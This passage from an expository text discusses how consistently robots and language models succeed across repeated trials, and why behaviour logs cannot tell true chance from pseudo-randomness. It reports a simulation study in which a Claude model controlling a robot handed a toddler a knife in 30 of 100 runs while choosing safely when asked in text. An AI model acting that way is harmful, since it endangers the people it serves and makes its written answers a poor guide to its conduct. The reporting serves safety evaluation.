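An average over any finite number of trials fluctuates, but this limit is practical, since four times as many runs roughly halve the fluctuation. The noise is also unpredictable only in practice, because it comes from a seeded generator. In a physical kitchen, variation from the same controller would add to variation from the motors, the lighting and the objects.

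### Succeeding every time

If a robot works 97% of the time and its failures are independent, a hospital that uses it 16 times a day would see at least one failure on about four days out of ten (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently for language models. It asked 18 models 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Each problem had four versions, and each model answered every version six times.

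The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a problem right in all of 16 tries, four on each of the problem's four versions. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Some other models' scores fell much further. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

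An average of 85.8% is much better than the 61% we would expect if every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Anyone who has tested the model on those questions can predict these errors. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, for which past answers show only how likely an error is.

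Results on one version of a problem were a weak guide to results on the other three. Among the 12 best models, most problems that caused any errors did so in only one version. In one spatial problem, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version. Together, the 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 errors on the other three versions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions had the same logic and a clear answer.

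Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not typical error rates. They also measure single answers, whereas a robot can often notice a mistake and try again. The results still matter for any robot that relies on a model to interpret camera images, because about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. If the same pattern holds for robots, a successful test in one corridor is weaker evidence about a nearly identical corridor than engineers might hope.

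Even many repeats of a test give the odds only under that test's conditions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The 95% range is about 22% to 40%, so the risk in that simulation is fairly well established. But when the researchers described the same situations in text and asked what to do, the models almost always chose safely. An estimate based on the written questions would have been far too low. The researchers designed the simulations to bring out failures, so the 30% is not a forecast for real homes either.

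### Why recordings cannot prove chance

A serious objection to all these measures is that they rely on what a robot has done, so they can fail to distinguish true chance from pseudo-randomness. Suppose two security robots turn left or right at each junction. One chooses with a quantum device, and the other with a good pseudo-random number generator, which is designed to pass the same statistical tests as true chance. After a million turns, each robot has gone left about half the time, and its earlier turns don't help to predict later ones. We would estimate an entropy rate of about 1 bit per turn and an excess entropy of about 0 for both robots, even though anyone with the seed can predict every turn of the second.

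Martius and Olbrich's analysis helps explain why the pattern is so hard to find. A deterministic system looks noisy if the observer uses too few successive readings to reconstruct its state. For a swinging pendulum, two or three readings are enough. But if a generator's internal state is 128 bits long, an observer needs about 128 turns to determine it. To discover the pattern by counting what usually comes next, the observer would have to see the same sequence of 128 turns at least twice. If the robot makes one turn a minute, the expected wait is tens of trillions of years.

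Statistical tests are more useful for showing that a robot is predictable. If a robot's turns contain a pattern that keeps holding in new data, they are not fair coin tosses. The tests found such a pattern for the fly in the Gobang program, where some numbers came up far too often. Short records can still mislead, because a robot that decides each turn by tossing a fair coin will turn left ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 sequences of ten turns.

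If no practical test can tell the two security robots apart, the difference between them doesn't matter against an intruder who can only watch, but it does matter if the intruder can steal the seed.

To show that a robot is unpredictable in principle, we therefore need evidence about what produces its behaviour. If its randomness comes from a pseudo-random generator, it is predictable in principle, because the generator's starting state determines its output. If it comes from a quantum device, the claim that it is unpredictable depends on quantum physics and on checks that the device works correctly. Even the public service that certifies random numbers from quantum correlations relies on the distance between the measurements as well as on the numbers.

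Recordings are even weaker evidence of Knightian unpredictability. Suppose the delivery robot turned left on 50% of its trips in March and 70% in April. Its log would look the same whether there were no stable odds to find or the hospital had moved its visiting hours on April 1.
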